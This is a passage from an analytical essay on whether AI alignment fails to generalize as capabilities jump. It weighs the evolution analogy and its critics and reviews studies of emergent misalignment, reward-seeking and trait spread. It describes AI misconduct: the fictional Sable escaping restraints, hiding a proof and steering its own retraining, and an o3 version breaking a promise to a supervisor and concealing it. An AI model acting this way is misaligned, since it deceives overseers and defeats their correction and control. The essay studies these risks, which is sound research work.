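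Condoms are much like action C in the mathematics AI example. People liked sex as much as before, but condoms gave them a new way to have it without producing children.

Soares treats human evolution as a precedent for a leap in capabilities and for alignment failing to follow. Humans pulled far ahead of every other species in a short stretch of evolutionary time, but they didn't come to want what evolution had selected them for. In a footnote, he applies the point about alignment to good test results. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to think that greatly enhanced chimpanzees would be any more likely than enhanced squirrels to give up hunger and eat only for fitness.

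He also concedes, in a parenthesis, that people have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee these difficulties and adjust the training. Most of his critics want to argue about how much better that chance is.

### Sucralose and birth control

The book makes the comparison in chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For". AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* presents the comparison as a warning to readers who expect that constantly selecting for friendly AIs will produce friendly AIs. Soares used it the same way on the podcast Clearer Thinking, when the host asked why the helpfulness of today's chatbots shouldn't give people hope.

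The economist Robin Hanson paraphrased the argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, published the same day as the book. In his paraphrase, even if you know how selection or training shaped a mind, you can predict little about what it will want under other conditions. It would have been very hard to predict that humans would like ice cream, sex with contraception, or sucralose, a sweetener with almost no usable energy. By the same reasoning, developers can't predict what an AI they train today will want once it is far more powerful.

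Sucralose is a weaker example than birth control. As *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out, evolution favoured reproduction, not calories for their own sake. People with plentiful sugar became obese, which harms health and fertility, so a sweetener without the calories brings them closer to what evolution favoured. Sucralose still illustrates well how hard such tastes are to predict, but only birth control clearly shows people working against what selection favoured.

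The Sable story starts three chapters after the analogy and relies on it for one important premise, that Sable's preferences are not the ones Galvanic wanted. The story explains the failure of the restraints separately, through Sable's new concepts, and attributes the leap in ability to memory, latent reasoning and parallel scaling. A reader who rejects the analogy could still believe that Sable would escape its restraints to solve more problems, but would have less reason to believe that it would end up with no use for people.

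### Pope's account of the human leap

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects both uses of the analogy. The essay won first prize in an Open Philanthropy essay contest.

He starts by arguing that genes build a brain that can learn, and equip it with reward signals such as pleasure and pain, but that an animal gets most of its knowledge from its own life. That knowledge is lost when the animal dies. Only the genes pass to the next generation, and selection changes them slowly.

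The brain learns much faster. Pope assumes, conservatively, that it makes two small updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 updates × about 630 million seconds ≈ 1.2 billion updates per generation

Evolution makes one update per generation. For most species the difference doesn't matter, because the 1.2 billion updates from learning are lost with each generation. Humans preserved some of them through speech, teaching and eventually books. Pope estimates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learned survived, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

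On this account, human brains improved smoothly, with no sudden jump in the quality of thinking. The leap came when culture removed a bottleneck. Pope argues that AI development has no such bottleneck, because gradient descent stores what a model learns directly in its weights. Developers train most new models from scratch, but each leading model uses so much more computing than the last that reusing earlier training would help only modestly. If each used ten times as much as its predecessor, for instance, all the earlier models together would have used about 11 percent as much as the newest.

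Pope makes a similar argument about birth control. In Soares's analogy, evolution trained humans in one environment and they then misbehaved in another. Pope objects that each person's brain learns afresh in the modern world, so ancient and modern humans are more like two AIs trained on different data. Two such AIs would naturally behave differently, so Pope thinks the difference is no evidence of how one trained AI will behave in a new situation.

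The strength of the analogy depends on how much of the mind comes from learning within a lifetime. Steven Byrnes, answering the LessWrong question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), agreed that evolution mostly designed a learning process. He also said that a rival school of psychology, which includes Steven Pinker, gives such learning a smaller role, and he thought Yudkowsky and Soares were closer to that school. If they are right about the brain, evolution did more of the training directly and the analogy is stronger.

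### Whether Sable's memory plays the part of culture

Pope names three conditions that an AI developer would have to meet to get a sharp left turn for the same reasons humans did. He thinks no sane developer would meet them, and compares doing so to fitting a car with landmines as hubcaps. Some of these conditions hold in the Sable story.

| Pope's condition | Human evolution | Sable |
|---|---|---|
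| An inner learning process whose own objective leaves out what the designer wants | Brains learn from rewards and surprises, not from fitness itself | Unclear: training discouraged escape, but nobody scores Sable's thinking during the night |
| Billions of times more learning inside than outside | About 1.2 billion brain updates for each step of evolution | Not met on the first night |
| No supervision of the inner process | Evolution doesn't step in when an animal learns the wrong thing | Largely met: the alarms are on, but they miss the new concepts |

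The most important feature is a fast learning process that starts to keep its results. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an entry in the book's supplement, compares the models of 2024, which lacked this feature, to people with a form of amnesia who remember the distant past but not what you told them yesterday. In a 2023 reply to Pope, Jan Kulveit suggested explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat to check whether the model had retained it. Pope is right that training keeps what it learns, but much of what models worked out after training was lost.

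Sable's long-term memory stops that waste, much as culture did for humans. Whether this could cause a leap as large as the human one depends on how much learning was wasted before. Suppose Galvanic trained Sable on ten trillion words. The 1.152 trillion vectors Sable produces on the first night would then add about 12 percent to the number of steps in its training. At that rate, Sable would need about six days to match its training and around 16 million years to reach a billion times that amount.

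The story therefore has a counterpart to culture, but not the huge amount of wasted learning that Pope thinks made culture so powerful. Counting steps is a crude measure, because a night spent on new ideas about how to think might help more than another trillion words of ordinary text, which is roughly the book's position.

Pope allows that AI could still improve very quickly in other ways, such as by doing AI research or by seeking out and refining its own training data. He considers the data route riskier, because feedback loops could carry an AI away from values people share, and because current models get their values much more from data than from design. He still expects the risk to be manageable, because training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations.

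Sable's plan to influence its own retraining exploits that effect. On page 128 of the book, in a passage quoted by AI in Context, Sable considers repeating a thought many times so that gradient descent will treat each repetition as having helped solve the mathematics problem. Pope's reassurance applies when people choose what the model practises, but here Sable makes that choice. Evolution has no parallel, because animals cannot write what they learn into their genes.

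### Replies to Pope

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, disputes nearly every step of Pope's argument. He argues that Pope's three conditions are stricter than necessary. An inner learner is just as dangerous if developers create it by accident. It only needs to be better at the things that matter, not a billion times better. The danger also remains if supervision exists but is ineffective. Evolution does supervise culture in a sense, because cultures that discourage having children, such as monastic orders, tend to stay small. But modern culture changes too fast for this to correct it.

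Mowshowitz also thinks that Pope's two routes to rapid progress closely resemble culture, in which people refine training data by writing better lessons for their children. He expects AIs that can do research to speed it up by orders of magnitude. The industrial age lasted centuries and the information age decades, and he expects the final stage to take a few years at most.

His most general argument is that human history is at least slightly bad news about AI. If civilization had developed steadily over millions of years, and people had turned out to care consciously about spreading their genes, everyone would have counted that as good news, so the actual history must count as bad news. This refutes Pope's title if "no evidence" means none at all, but it doesn't show that the evidence is strong. The more the mechanisms of human evolution and AI development differ, the less the history of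 one should change anyone's expectations about the other.

Kulveit disputes the history instead. Animals could pass on learning long before humans did, including by teaching and imitation. In certain areas of the monkey brain, about 10 percent of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same. If saving what a generation learned was so valuable, it is odd that most of the benefit went unrealized for so long. Kulveit suggests that culture may have mattered for a different reason, as a new evolutionary process that ran on many brains at once and led to useful discoveries such as fire and trade. He doesn't claim to know, but he argues that nobody understands the human leap well enough to rule out something similar in AI.

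That is a fair objection to Pope's confidence, but it also weakens Soares's argument. If nobody knows why the leap happened, it is hard to predict which AI systems would repeat it. A commenter added that imitation conveys far less information than speech, because it shows how to do something but not why it works.

Another comment, under Pope's essay, points to a second leap, when farming societies became vastly more capable than other human groups even though both already had modern brains and culture. Pope's bottleneck was gone by then, so it can't be the whole explanation.

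In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes writes that Pope's account of culture concentrates on how people generate and transmit ideas, and neglects how they select good ones and build on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data from outside. They can tell, often without a formal check, whether an idea makes sense. An AI with this ability could go far beyond its training data, and Pope would underestimate it by focusing on new data and experiments.

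This is the reply most directly relevant to Sable, which spends its night much like the mathematicians. Sable's memory would be of little use without good judgment about what to remember.

### Byrnes's story of Ev

Byrnes disagrees with Pope about culture but agrees that evolution is a poor model for training an AI. He instead imagines a demigod named Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a brain that can learn and innate drives. Pain keeps them from injury, and a taste for sugar leads them to food. She tests her design in the Africa of the time, makes some adjustments, finds that it works, and then leaves the humans alone until 2025.

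Ev stands for AI developers, and a human lifetime of learning stands for training. Her long absence stands for a period in which AIs work things out on their own, without people understanding and approving each step. The story doesn't depend on natural selection being wasteful, so Pope's main criticism of the old analogy doesn't apply.

When Ev comes back, she is surprised by much of what people do. They care intensely about the position of Jupiter. They take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them, and hormonal birth control because they want to decide when to have children. She also gave them a drive to explore, which they satisfy indoors with video games. Byrnes thinks some of these examples show that culture tends to find ever more direct ways of satisfying innate drives, even though many individuals don't want that for themselves.

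He calls the underlying process a self-generated distribution shift. People's own discoveries kept changing their options, until they lived in a world Ev had never tested them in. Their brains and drives were basically the same as when she left. This supports Soares's claim that an agent's aims can diverge from its designer's intentions even if the agent's design doesn't change.

Whether Ev should be disappointed is less clear. Byrnes summarizes the writers Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who think evolution did fairly well. Humans haven't died out, most still want children at some point, and their descendants may one day settle other planets. Byrnes answers that Ev is fictional, so readers can give her whatever goal they like. She might be delighted or appalled by people who replaced their DNA with something more durable. He insists only that she would be surprised and AI developers might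 be too.

Surprise is a weaker conclusion than the one Yudkowsky and Soares draw, since a surprising outcome need not be disastrous. One reader objected that Ev gave her humans only a few crude drives, whereas developers train language models on millions of human stories, court judgments and works of philosophy. Byrnes replied that this missed his main concern, how values would hold up under repeated self-generated shifts that current models hadn't yet gone through.

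Galvanic resembles an Ev who is away only briefly. It tests Sable under one set of conditions, starts the run and finds out in the morning what it produced. But Galvanic could have checked after ten minutes, and Byrnes himself considers closer supervision an important difference between developers and Ev.

### Breeding for friendliness

In his 2022 response to Yudkowsky's list, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, compared AI developers to animal breeders rather than to natural selection, because developers deliberately shape what they train. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely show both traits across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might not break down until human abilities were far beyond today's.

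*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a LessWrong response to chapter 4, compares AI training to dog breeding. It notes that over some ten thousand years with people, dogs developed lower levels of stress hormones than wolves and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. The post argues that asking whether humans want genetic fitness is like asking whether an AI wants its reward score, and that it is more useful to ask whether an animal shows the particular behaviour breeders selected for, which dogs mostly do.

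If training AIs is like breeding dogs for friendliness, it should therefore produce friendly AIs, at least in situations like those their developers selected for. It is less clear what to expect in other situations. The same post describes hypothetical superintelligent dogs that love their owners but would rather have better ones, and replace humanity with ideal companions who never tire of playing. These dogs would still be friendly by the standard their breeders used.

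Members of MIRI have been slow to answer Christiano. When a LessWrong commenter complained that the book's supplement for chapter 4 seemed to contain no response to him, a MIRI staff member gave a personal reply, arguing that selection controls only the traits that somebody is checking. Tigers are a bright orange that humans find conspicuous, but their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so nothing selected against the colour. Breeders selected pugs and bulldogs for flat faces and got breathing problems too. The staff member added that AIs can vary in many more ways than dogs, and that developers don't know which traits they are failing to check.

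The commenter replied that neural networks are more predictable than this suggests. Training favours simple solutions, and in experiments, separate training runs often arrive at closely related ones. This is evidence against the idea that an AI's preferences would differ with every training run. However, training could still reliably produce bad preferences, and the commenter agreed that developers might choose the wrong data.

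The supplement gives another reason why dogs may be too hopeful a precedent. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, and each can take one of four forms, which needs two bits:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much as the human genome. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that natural selection sometimes made our ancestors honest because it had no room to encode a complete guide to lying, and genes for real friendship were a compact way to produce creatures that looked like good friends. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can produce the appearance of friendship without real friendship. Dog breeders also had the advantage of working through a small genome.

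The LessWrong post on breeding draws the opposite lesson from the same fact. A large language model can describe in detail what people want from a companion, while no dog's genes contain that concept. Gradient descent can also adjust every weight directly, while a breeder has to wait for useful variation to appear. The post accepts that understanding a value is different from holding it, but argues that training can connect the two, as when a model recognizes that a user is in distress and responds gently.

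Yudkowsky and Soares answer that predicting what drunk people will say doesn't require getting drunk. That is true, but developers also reward the model for behaving well, and the dispute is about what that reward reinforces. A gentle reply to a distressed user could come from real concern or from a well-learned pattern of conversation. The post itself warns against relying too heavily on any analogy, because gradient descent has quirks of its own. For example, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many other ways, which seldom happens with people.

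The comparison with breeding also fits Galvanic's retraining of Sable poorly, because Sable arranges for the retraining to select for the wrong trait. When dog breeders select for the wrong trait, the dogs haven't planned it.

### MacAskill and Gillen on chapter 4

The philosopher Will MacAskill made the breeding objection more specific in his review of the book. He doesn't dismiss the danger, and in a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he said he had put the risk from AI at 1 to 10 percent and called the current situation crazy. He objects to the book's assumption of a sudden jump in ability, and separately, he thinks the comparison with evolution makes alignment look harder than it is.

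MacAskill accepts the analogy as a simple picture of how training works, and as a reminder that, in new conditions, a system may not do what its makers trained it to do. But evolution wasn't trying to make animals that would pursue fitness in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas developers will be trying to do the equivalent with AI. They can watch an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to trip it up. They can shape an individual mind in fine detail during training and look inside it, at least partially. And they can train against a desire for power or replication, which evolution strongly rewarded.

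Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied that this misstates chapter 4. In his reading, the analogy is meant to show only that training and the resulting preferences are related in complicated ways that nobody understands well. The book needs further premises to conclude that alignment is out of reach. Developers would have to find the complications hard to notice and hard to correct, and some complications would have to stay hidden until an AI had thought for a long time, reflected on itself or built other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares say in the chapter that if all the problems showed up early and had easy solutions, they would claim only that everyone dies "if any fool builds it".

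Gillen grants that MacAskill's list can be read as an attack on those premises, since testing and inspection might reveal complications and finer training might remove them. But he thinks the strange behaviour of current models shows that today's methods don't do this well enough. He also thinks MacAskill ignored the complications that would appear only late.

One participant in the discussion thought Gillen was holding MacAskill to a standard of precision that the book doesn't meet, and that few readers would find Gillen's version of the argument in the book. Gillen had written that the analogy concerned a single training run, meaning gradient descent alone, without people examining the results and making changes. Real developers do both constantly. If the analogy leaves that out, the book needs a separate argument that their corrections will fail, and Gillen himself noted that chapter 4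 doesn't support the premise that complications are hard to correct.

Another participant defended the evolution analogy against the comparison with breeding. Humans went from having few options to being able to remake their surroundings, and a chatbot that became able to take over would go through a similar change. Dogs never went through such a change under breeding. Developers can't easily test how an AI would behave after it, since an AI clever enough to be dangerous may not believe that a chance to take over is real.

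## The opposite claim: that alignment generalizes further

Pope and Christiano think evolution is a poor guide to AI training. The AI researcher Beren Millidge goes further and reverses the 2022 claim. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), he argues that an AI's sense of which outcomes people want should carry over to new situations better than its ability to bring them about.

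Millidge started from a passing remark in a paper on training language models with human feedback. That method often uses two models. A policy writes the answers, and a reward model, trained on people's ratings, predicts how much people would like each one. The paper conjectured that the reward model usually generalizes better than the policy. Millidge saw that this bore on a central part of the case for doom. If the ability to judge outcomes generalizes further than the ability to act, an AI that grows more capable should still be able to tell good outcomes from bad ones.

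### Why judging may be easier than doing

Checking an answer often takes much less work than finding one. A single multiplication confirms that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but finding the factors of 8,633 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 24 divisions. The difference grows quickly with larger numbers. Millidge thinks the same holds for the world in general, where most people can tell whether an imagined situation would be good but few could bring it about.

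He finds support in how developers build reward models. They often just attach a small network, or even a single layer, to a large language model that already has most of the knowledge needed. If such a small addition can turn that knowledge into useful judgments, judging must be fairly easy once a model has the knowledge.

Caution is also easier when judging outcomes than when producing them. An AI that isn't sure whether an outcome would be good can assume it would be bad and avoid it. An engineer who isn't sure whether a bridge will hold can also refuse to build it, but refusing doesn't help the engineer build one that will.

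Millidge's other two arguments are about people. Small children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. Adults, he thinks, rarely get into trouble by mistaking bad situations for good ones. More often they don't know what they want or can't achieve it. This last argument is the least convincing, since many political disasters began with people who sincerely thought a terrible plan was good.

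He expects language models to learn human values largely as a by-product of learning to predict text. People constantly write about what they praise, resent or forgive, so a model has to predict these judgments to predict text well. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who reviewed the book's argument shortly before he joined Anthropic, sees an important difference from natural selection. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, but language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in training, which he thinks makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives.

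Ramana Kumar, one of the DeepMind researchers who divided the sharp left turn into three claims, had already collected nine arguments that capabilities generalize further than alignment and seven arguments against this in "Will capabilities generalise more?" (2022). One argument against it is that capability requires a lot of knowledge, while alignment only requires pointing the AI at the right part of that knowledge. For example, training GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, but training it further to summarize text cost only thousands. Another is that developers can use capable AIs to help oversee other AIs. Overseers also have advantages that the AI lacks, since they can examine its weights and test it in invented situations.

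### What corrects a wrong goal

Yudkowsky's main reason for the asymmetry is that reality "hits back" at false beliefs. If an AI wrongly predicts that a bridge will hold, the bridge falls and the AI can learn from its mistake. He sees no similar correction for a goal that matches the intended one on every test but differs from it elsewhere.

Kumar's list includes the direct reply that training on human preferences hits back too. A model loses points for insulting a user, just as it does for getting a sum wrong. In the discussion that followed, one reader objected that the score isn't the same as what people want, because an AI can also raise its score by deceiving its raters. Another answered that the score doesn't have to be safe to maximize, because it is a tool for reshaping the AI, which may not be trying to maximize it. In this view, penalizing the lies that people catch might make an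 AI honest, even if "always get a high score" would be a terrible goal.

This is the main point in dispute. Training could produce an AI that values what the raters meant to reward, or one that values the rating itself. Both would do equally well as long as the raters make no mistakes.

Millidge's arguments mostly concern whether an AI can judge, rather than whether its judgments control what it does. He admits that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in the parts of an AI that act from habit rather than by planning. He also warns that a policy trained too hard to score well on a reward model can find flaws in that model, especially if the policy is much more sophisticated than the reward model.

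An example with invented numbers shows why that warning matters. Suppose a reward model scores 9,999 of every 10,000 answers correctly but gives the top score to the other one, which is harmful. A weak policy that picks the best of 10 random answers has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding a harmful one. A stronger policy that picks from 100,000 has a better than 99.99 percent chance. The reward model is equally accurate in both cases, but the stronger policy searches enough answers to find its mistakes. A reward model can therefore generalize very well on average and still fail when the policy's capabilities increase sharply.

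*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes a different objection. Neural network training favours simple solutions, which helps intelligent behaviour generalise, presumably because one general way of thinking is simpler than thousands of separate tricks. The post argues that this preference helps much less with behaviour that fits human values. On this view, the main problem isn't that AIs will misunderstand what their supervisors want, so much of what Millidge says about understanding could be right even if his conclusion is wrong.

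### How much the AI learns on its own

Byrnes thinks that both claims can be right under different conditions. He illustrates the optimistic claim with a "super-plague", which he has no idea how to make but is firmly against. People can likewise have preferences about things that neither they nor their AIs can do yet. If they can pass these preferences on to an AI, the preferences can still guide it when it is far more capable than it is now.

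Pessimists reply that an AI that keeps building on its own discoveries may not hold those preferences firmly enough. Feedback from the world would keep correcting its skills but not its aims.

Much therefore depends on how closely people supervise this process. If they consider each discovery before the AI builds on it, they can give feedback on the new options it opens up. Byrnes suspects that many optimists have this arrangement in mind because it is how people use chatbots today. He doesn't expect it to last, because developers will eventually build AIs that can do the whole process alone. He thinks plans in which AI makes safety research ten times faster already depend on such AIs.

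The AI's good motives might also survive without supervision. An obedient AI asked to design a protein could apply all its creativity to the protein rather than to finding new ways of satisfying its own drives. Byrnes considers this neither safe by default nor doomed. Developers could also try to give the AI an explicit goal, which Ev, the designer in his story, never managed to do with her humans. But that goal would have to survive repeated changes in the AI's concepts, and there is no precedent for this, so he leans towards pessimism.

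He mentions one more option, which he calls a cop-out. Developers could give AIs humanlike social and moral drives and accept whatever the AIs end up wanting, as people already do with their children's generation.

Sable's first night is close to the unsupervised end of the scale. For sixteen hours nobody approves its ideas, and the alarms can detect only old ones. By the book's conversion, Sable does about fourteen thousand years of thinking that night, about a seventh of the 100,000 years for which Ev leaves her humans alone.

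Sable's work on mathematics makes the imbalance worse. Byrnes points out that programs called proof assistants can check a formal proof with certainty, so an AI can improve at mathematics without human help. These programs can't check whether the AI ought to stay in its data centre. Galvanic has therefore given Sable a task in which its skills can improve with very little supervision, while its aims still need as much supervision as ever.

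More frequent checks alone would not have moved Sable far along the scale. If Galvanic had paused the run every ten minutes, it would have had 96 chances to intervene, but Sable would have produced 12 billion vectors between pauses. Even if each vector translated into a single word, a person reading 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about 171 years to read them. Galvanic would have to rely on other AIs to read them, and in the story its AI interpreters can't make much sense of the new language. To count as supervised in Byrnes's sense, Sable would have had to think more slowly or in a form that its overseers could follow.

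The supervision that resumes in the morning is worse than it looks, because Sable has prepared the answers that Galvanic will reinforce. Byrnes's account therefore favours the 2022 claim for this night, but not for AI in general, since a company could decide not to run its model this way.

### Strange motives without catastrophe

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with strange motives will end up creating a future that is worthless to people. Carlsmith accepts that current training may well produce strange motives, but he doubts that they lead to catastrophe so reliably, because he thinks the outcome depends on what people need the AI's motives to do.

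If an AI is supposed to optimize the whole future, its values have to be almost exactly right. Carlsmith grants, at least for this argument, that the best future according to slightly wrong values could be nearly worthless according to the right ones. But he would rather developers aimed instead for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to "go rogue" by, for example, resisting shutdown or seizing power. He also points out that an AI with perfect long-term values would probably take over too, if it easily could, because it would expect to manage the future better than people. So correcting an AI's long-term goals isn't the right way to prevent a takeover.

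Honest people usually rule out lies, then choose among the remaining options for other reasons. They don't usually search for the most honest thing they could say. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matches honesty throughout training. The second AI might still refuse to lie in every dangerous situation it meets. Two people can disagree about whether some far-fetched case counts as lying and both be trustworthy. Image classifiers give him some hope that this works for AIs. They misclassify certain altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person, so they clearly don't process images as people do, yet they can still recognize cats in new photographs.

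The mathematics AI from the earlier example shows how a refusal could make a wrong objective harmless. Under its learned objective, seizing other people's computers (action C) scores 9, and solving the problem thoroughly on the company's computers (action A) scores 5. Suppose training has also made the AI averse to seizing computers, which takes 6 points off C. C then scores 3 and the AI chooses A, even though it still values the extra solutions as much as before.

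Fear of failure could have the same effect. Suppose the AI has no such aversion, but an attempt at C has only a 50 percent chance of success and a failed attempt scores −5:

0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2

The AI still prefers A. But if its chance of success rises to 99 percent, the attempt is worth 8.86 and the AI goes ahead.

Carlsmith thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares usually assume something like the 99 percent case. They argue in chapter 5 that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI a reason to seize power, but its other motives and the risk of failure might outweigh that reason, especially in AIs that aren't yet overwhelmingly powerful.

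Carlsmith also complains that people often count an AI's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard without counting good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. Soares has a partial answer, since he said in advance that he expects good behaviour before the turn. But Carlsmith adds that when current models deceive people or resist shutdown, they mostly do it for reasons people can understand, such as completing a task. He hasn't yet seen a worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of an alien long-term goal.

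Yudkowsky and Soares answer part of this in the book's online supplement, where they write that a superintelligence would "constantly be in situations that are radically unlike its training environment", simply because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith finds this plausible but avoidable, because developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. Galvanic does almost the opposite, since Sable becomes more capable during the run and Galvanic releases it to customers within days.

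The book's best answer is probably the story's own account of how Sable's restraints fail. Carlsmith lists several ways a refusal could fail. For example, the AI might find a way to take over without doing anything it counts as lying, or its concepts might change. An AI that learned the concept of lying under one theory of the world might find that the concept no longer applies once it adopts another, as when physicists went from Newton's mechanics to quantum mechanics. This is very close to what happens in Sable's first hour. A filter can tolerate a slightly inaccurate concept, but not one that no longer applies. In the mathematics example, the AI would no longer recognize C as the thing it is averse to, so C would score 9 again.

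The story gives less support to the idea that fear of failure works as a safeguard. Sable would lose if Galvanic discovered its plan, and it responds to that risk by hiding a proof and waiting rather than obeying.

Carlsmith doesn't recommend relying on any of this for long. He says that if smarter-than-human AIs have strange motives, depending on them to turn down opportunities for power is extremely dangerous. He hopes that less powerful AIs will follow instructions about as well as current ones do, and that people can use those AIs' work to find something better.

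### How traits spread in training

Researchers can test on existing models whether good or bad behavior spreads beyond the situations in which a model learned it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user about the security holes. The models also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

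Anthropic reported something similar in November 2025, this time starting from reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as evidence that training on open cheating increases misaligned behaviour in unrelated situations. Developers can partly prevent this by telling the model during training that the cheating is allowed, a technique called "inoculation prompting". How the model interprets its behaviour therefore seems to affect how far the behaviour spreads.

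These results are alarming, but they also give optimists reason to think that a little good conduct might change a model's general character, as a little bad conduct can. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They built realistic situations in fields such as health, science and education, and rewarded models for traits including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility. The models improved on several broader tests of alignment, which shows that good traits can spread too.

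Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with public models and their own training data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, for 100 steps, and in each step it answered 32 prompts 16 times each. The model then behaved better in areas the training didn't cover, and it became harder to corrupt by asking it to play a bad character. The effect was much weaker in two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data wasn't good enough for these models, and that newer models had less room for improvement.

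None of this shows whether a model that behaves well values good conduct or the score. The two kinds of model act alike as long as the grader, the automatic process that scores answers in training, rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished between them by changing what models believed about the grader.

They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained models to predict the text. One copy of a model might learn that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code while users prefer single ones, and another copy would learn the reverse. If the first copy uses double quotation marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader rather than the users. The documents had to describe both preferences because, in early trials that mentioned only one authority, models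 tended to assume that the others wanted the same thing.

To check the method, the researchers first trained three models to please a known authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right authority, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. For each version they trained 36 altered copies and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. The later versions sided with the grader more strongly. Their choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed much less, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

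Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

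The late version was more dishonest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Training had made its conduct depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

This counts against Millidge's argument. In one published example, the late version wrote in its reasoning that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure and that the grader would only run the tests. It then made the promise and broke it without telling the user, although it had correctly identified what its developers wanted. The researchers chose that example because it was striking, but the percentages suggest that the behaviour was common.

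However, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find this effect when it applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after similar training. The effect also varied a lot among models that other researchers had trained to cheat. The grader's influence on one coding habit, averaged over the comparisons with other authorities, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

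### Why some traits win

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is:

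change in a trait's average = covariance of reward and trait ÷ average reward

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to earn more reward. Suppose a model gives ten answers, of which five are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. Four of the correct answers sound boastful, but only one of the wrong ones does, so boasting starts at 50 percent. Dividing the covariance of 0.15 by the average reward of 0.5 gives a predicted rise of 30 points, to 80 percent, which is the share of correct answers that sound boastful. Boasting spread because it happened to accompany correct answers, even though nobody rewarded it directly.

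The researchers confirmed this pattern in a toy model whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. A trait with no effect on the reward became more common when it went along with high quality and less common when it went along with poor quality. They also tested the equation on small language models. The same mechanism can spread good or bad traits, depending on which ones accompany success.

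Reward-seeking has an advantage over most other traits because it can increase reward on almost any task. If developers spread the same amount of training over 100 kinds of task instead of 10, a habit that helps with only one kind gets a tenth as much practice, while working out what the grader rewards gets as much as before. Van der Weij and colleagues therefore predict that more varied training will favour strategies like reward-seeking if the total amount of compute stays the same. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

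This changes the 2022 argument without making it much more reassuring. Soares saw no strong force pulling an AI towards any particular objective. The newer work suggests there may be one, but that it pulls towards seeking a high score. Varied training should also favour a sincere wish to do what people intend, since that too would be useful in every kind of task. But reward-seeking gains the advantage wherever the grader makes mistakes, because a sincere model then loses points for doing the right thing.

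The toy model in *Trait Hitchhiking* also showed that a trait can't spread or disappear if no action in training displays it. The mathematics AI's willingness to seize other people's computers is such a trait, because the AI can choose only between A and B in training. In real networks, though, training on one kind of answer can change others, as emergent misalignment shows, so training the AI to choose well between A and B might still teach it to refuse C. But none of the experiments put a model through a sudden gain in capability that made something like C possible. The studies of emergent misalignment, cheating and beneficial traits changed how models behaved far more than what they could do. The versions of o3 did become more capable, but gradually, and in a training run that OpenAI controlled throughout.

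## How sudden the jump in ability has to be

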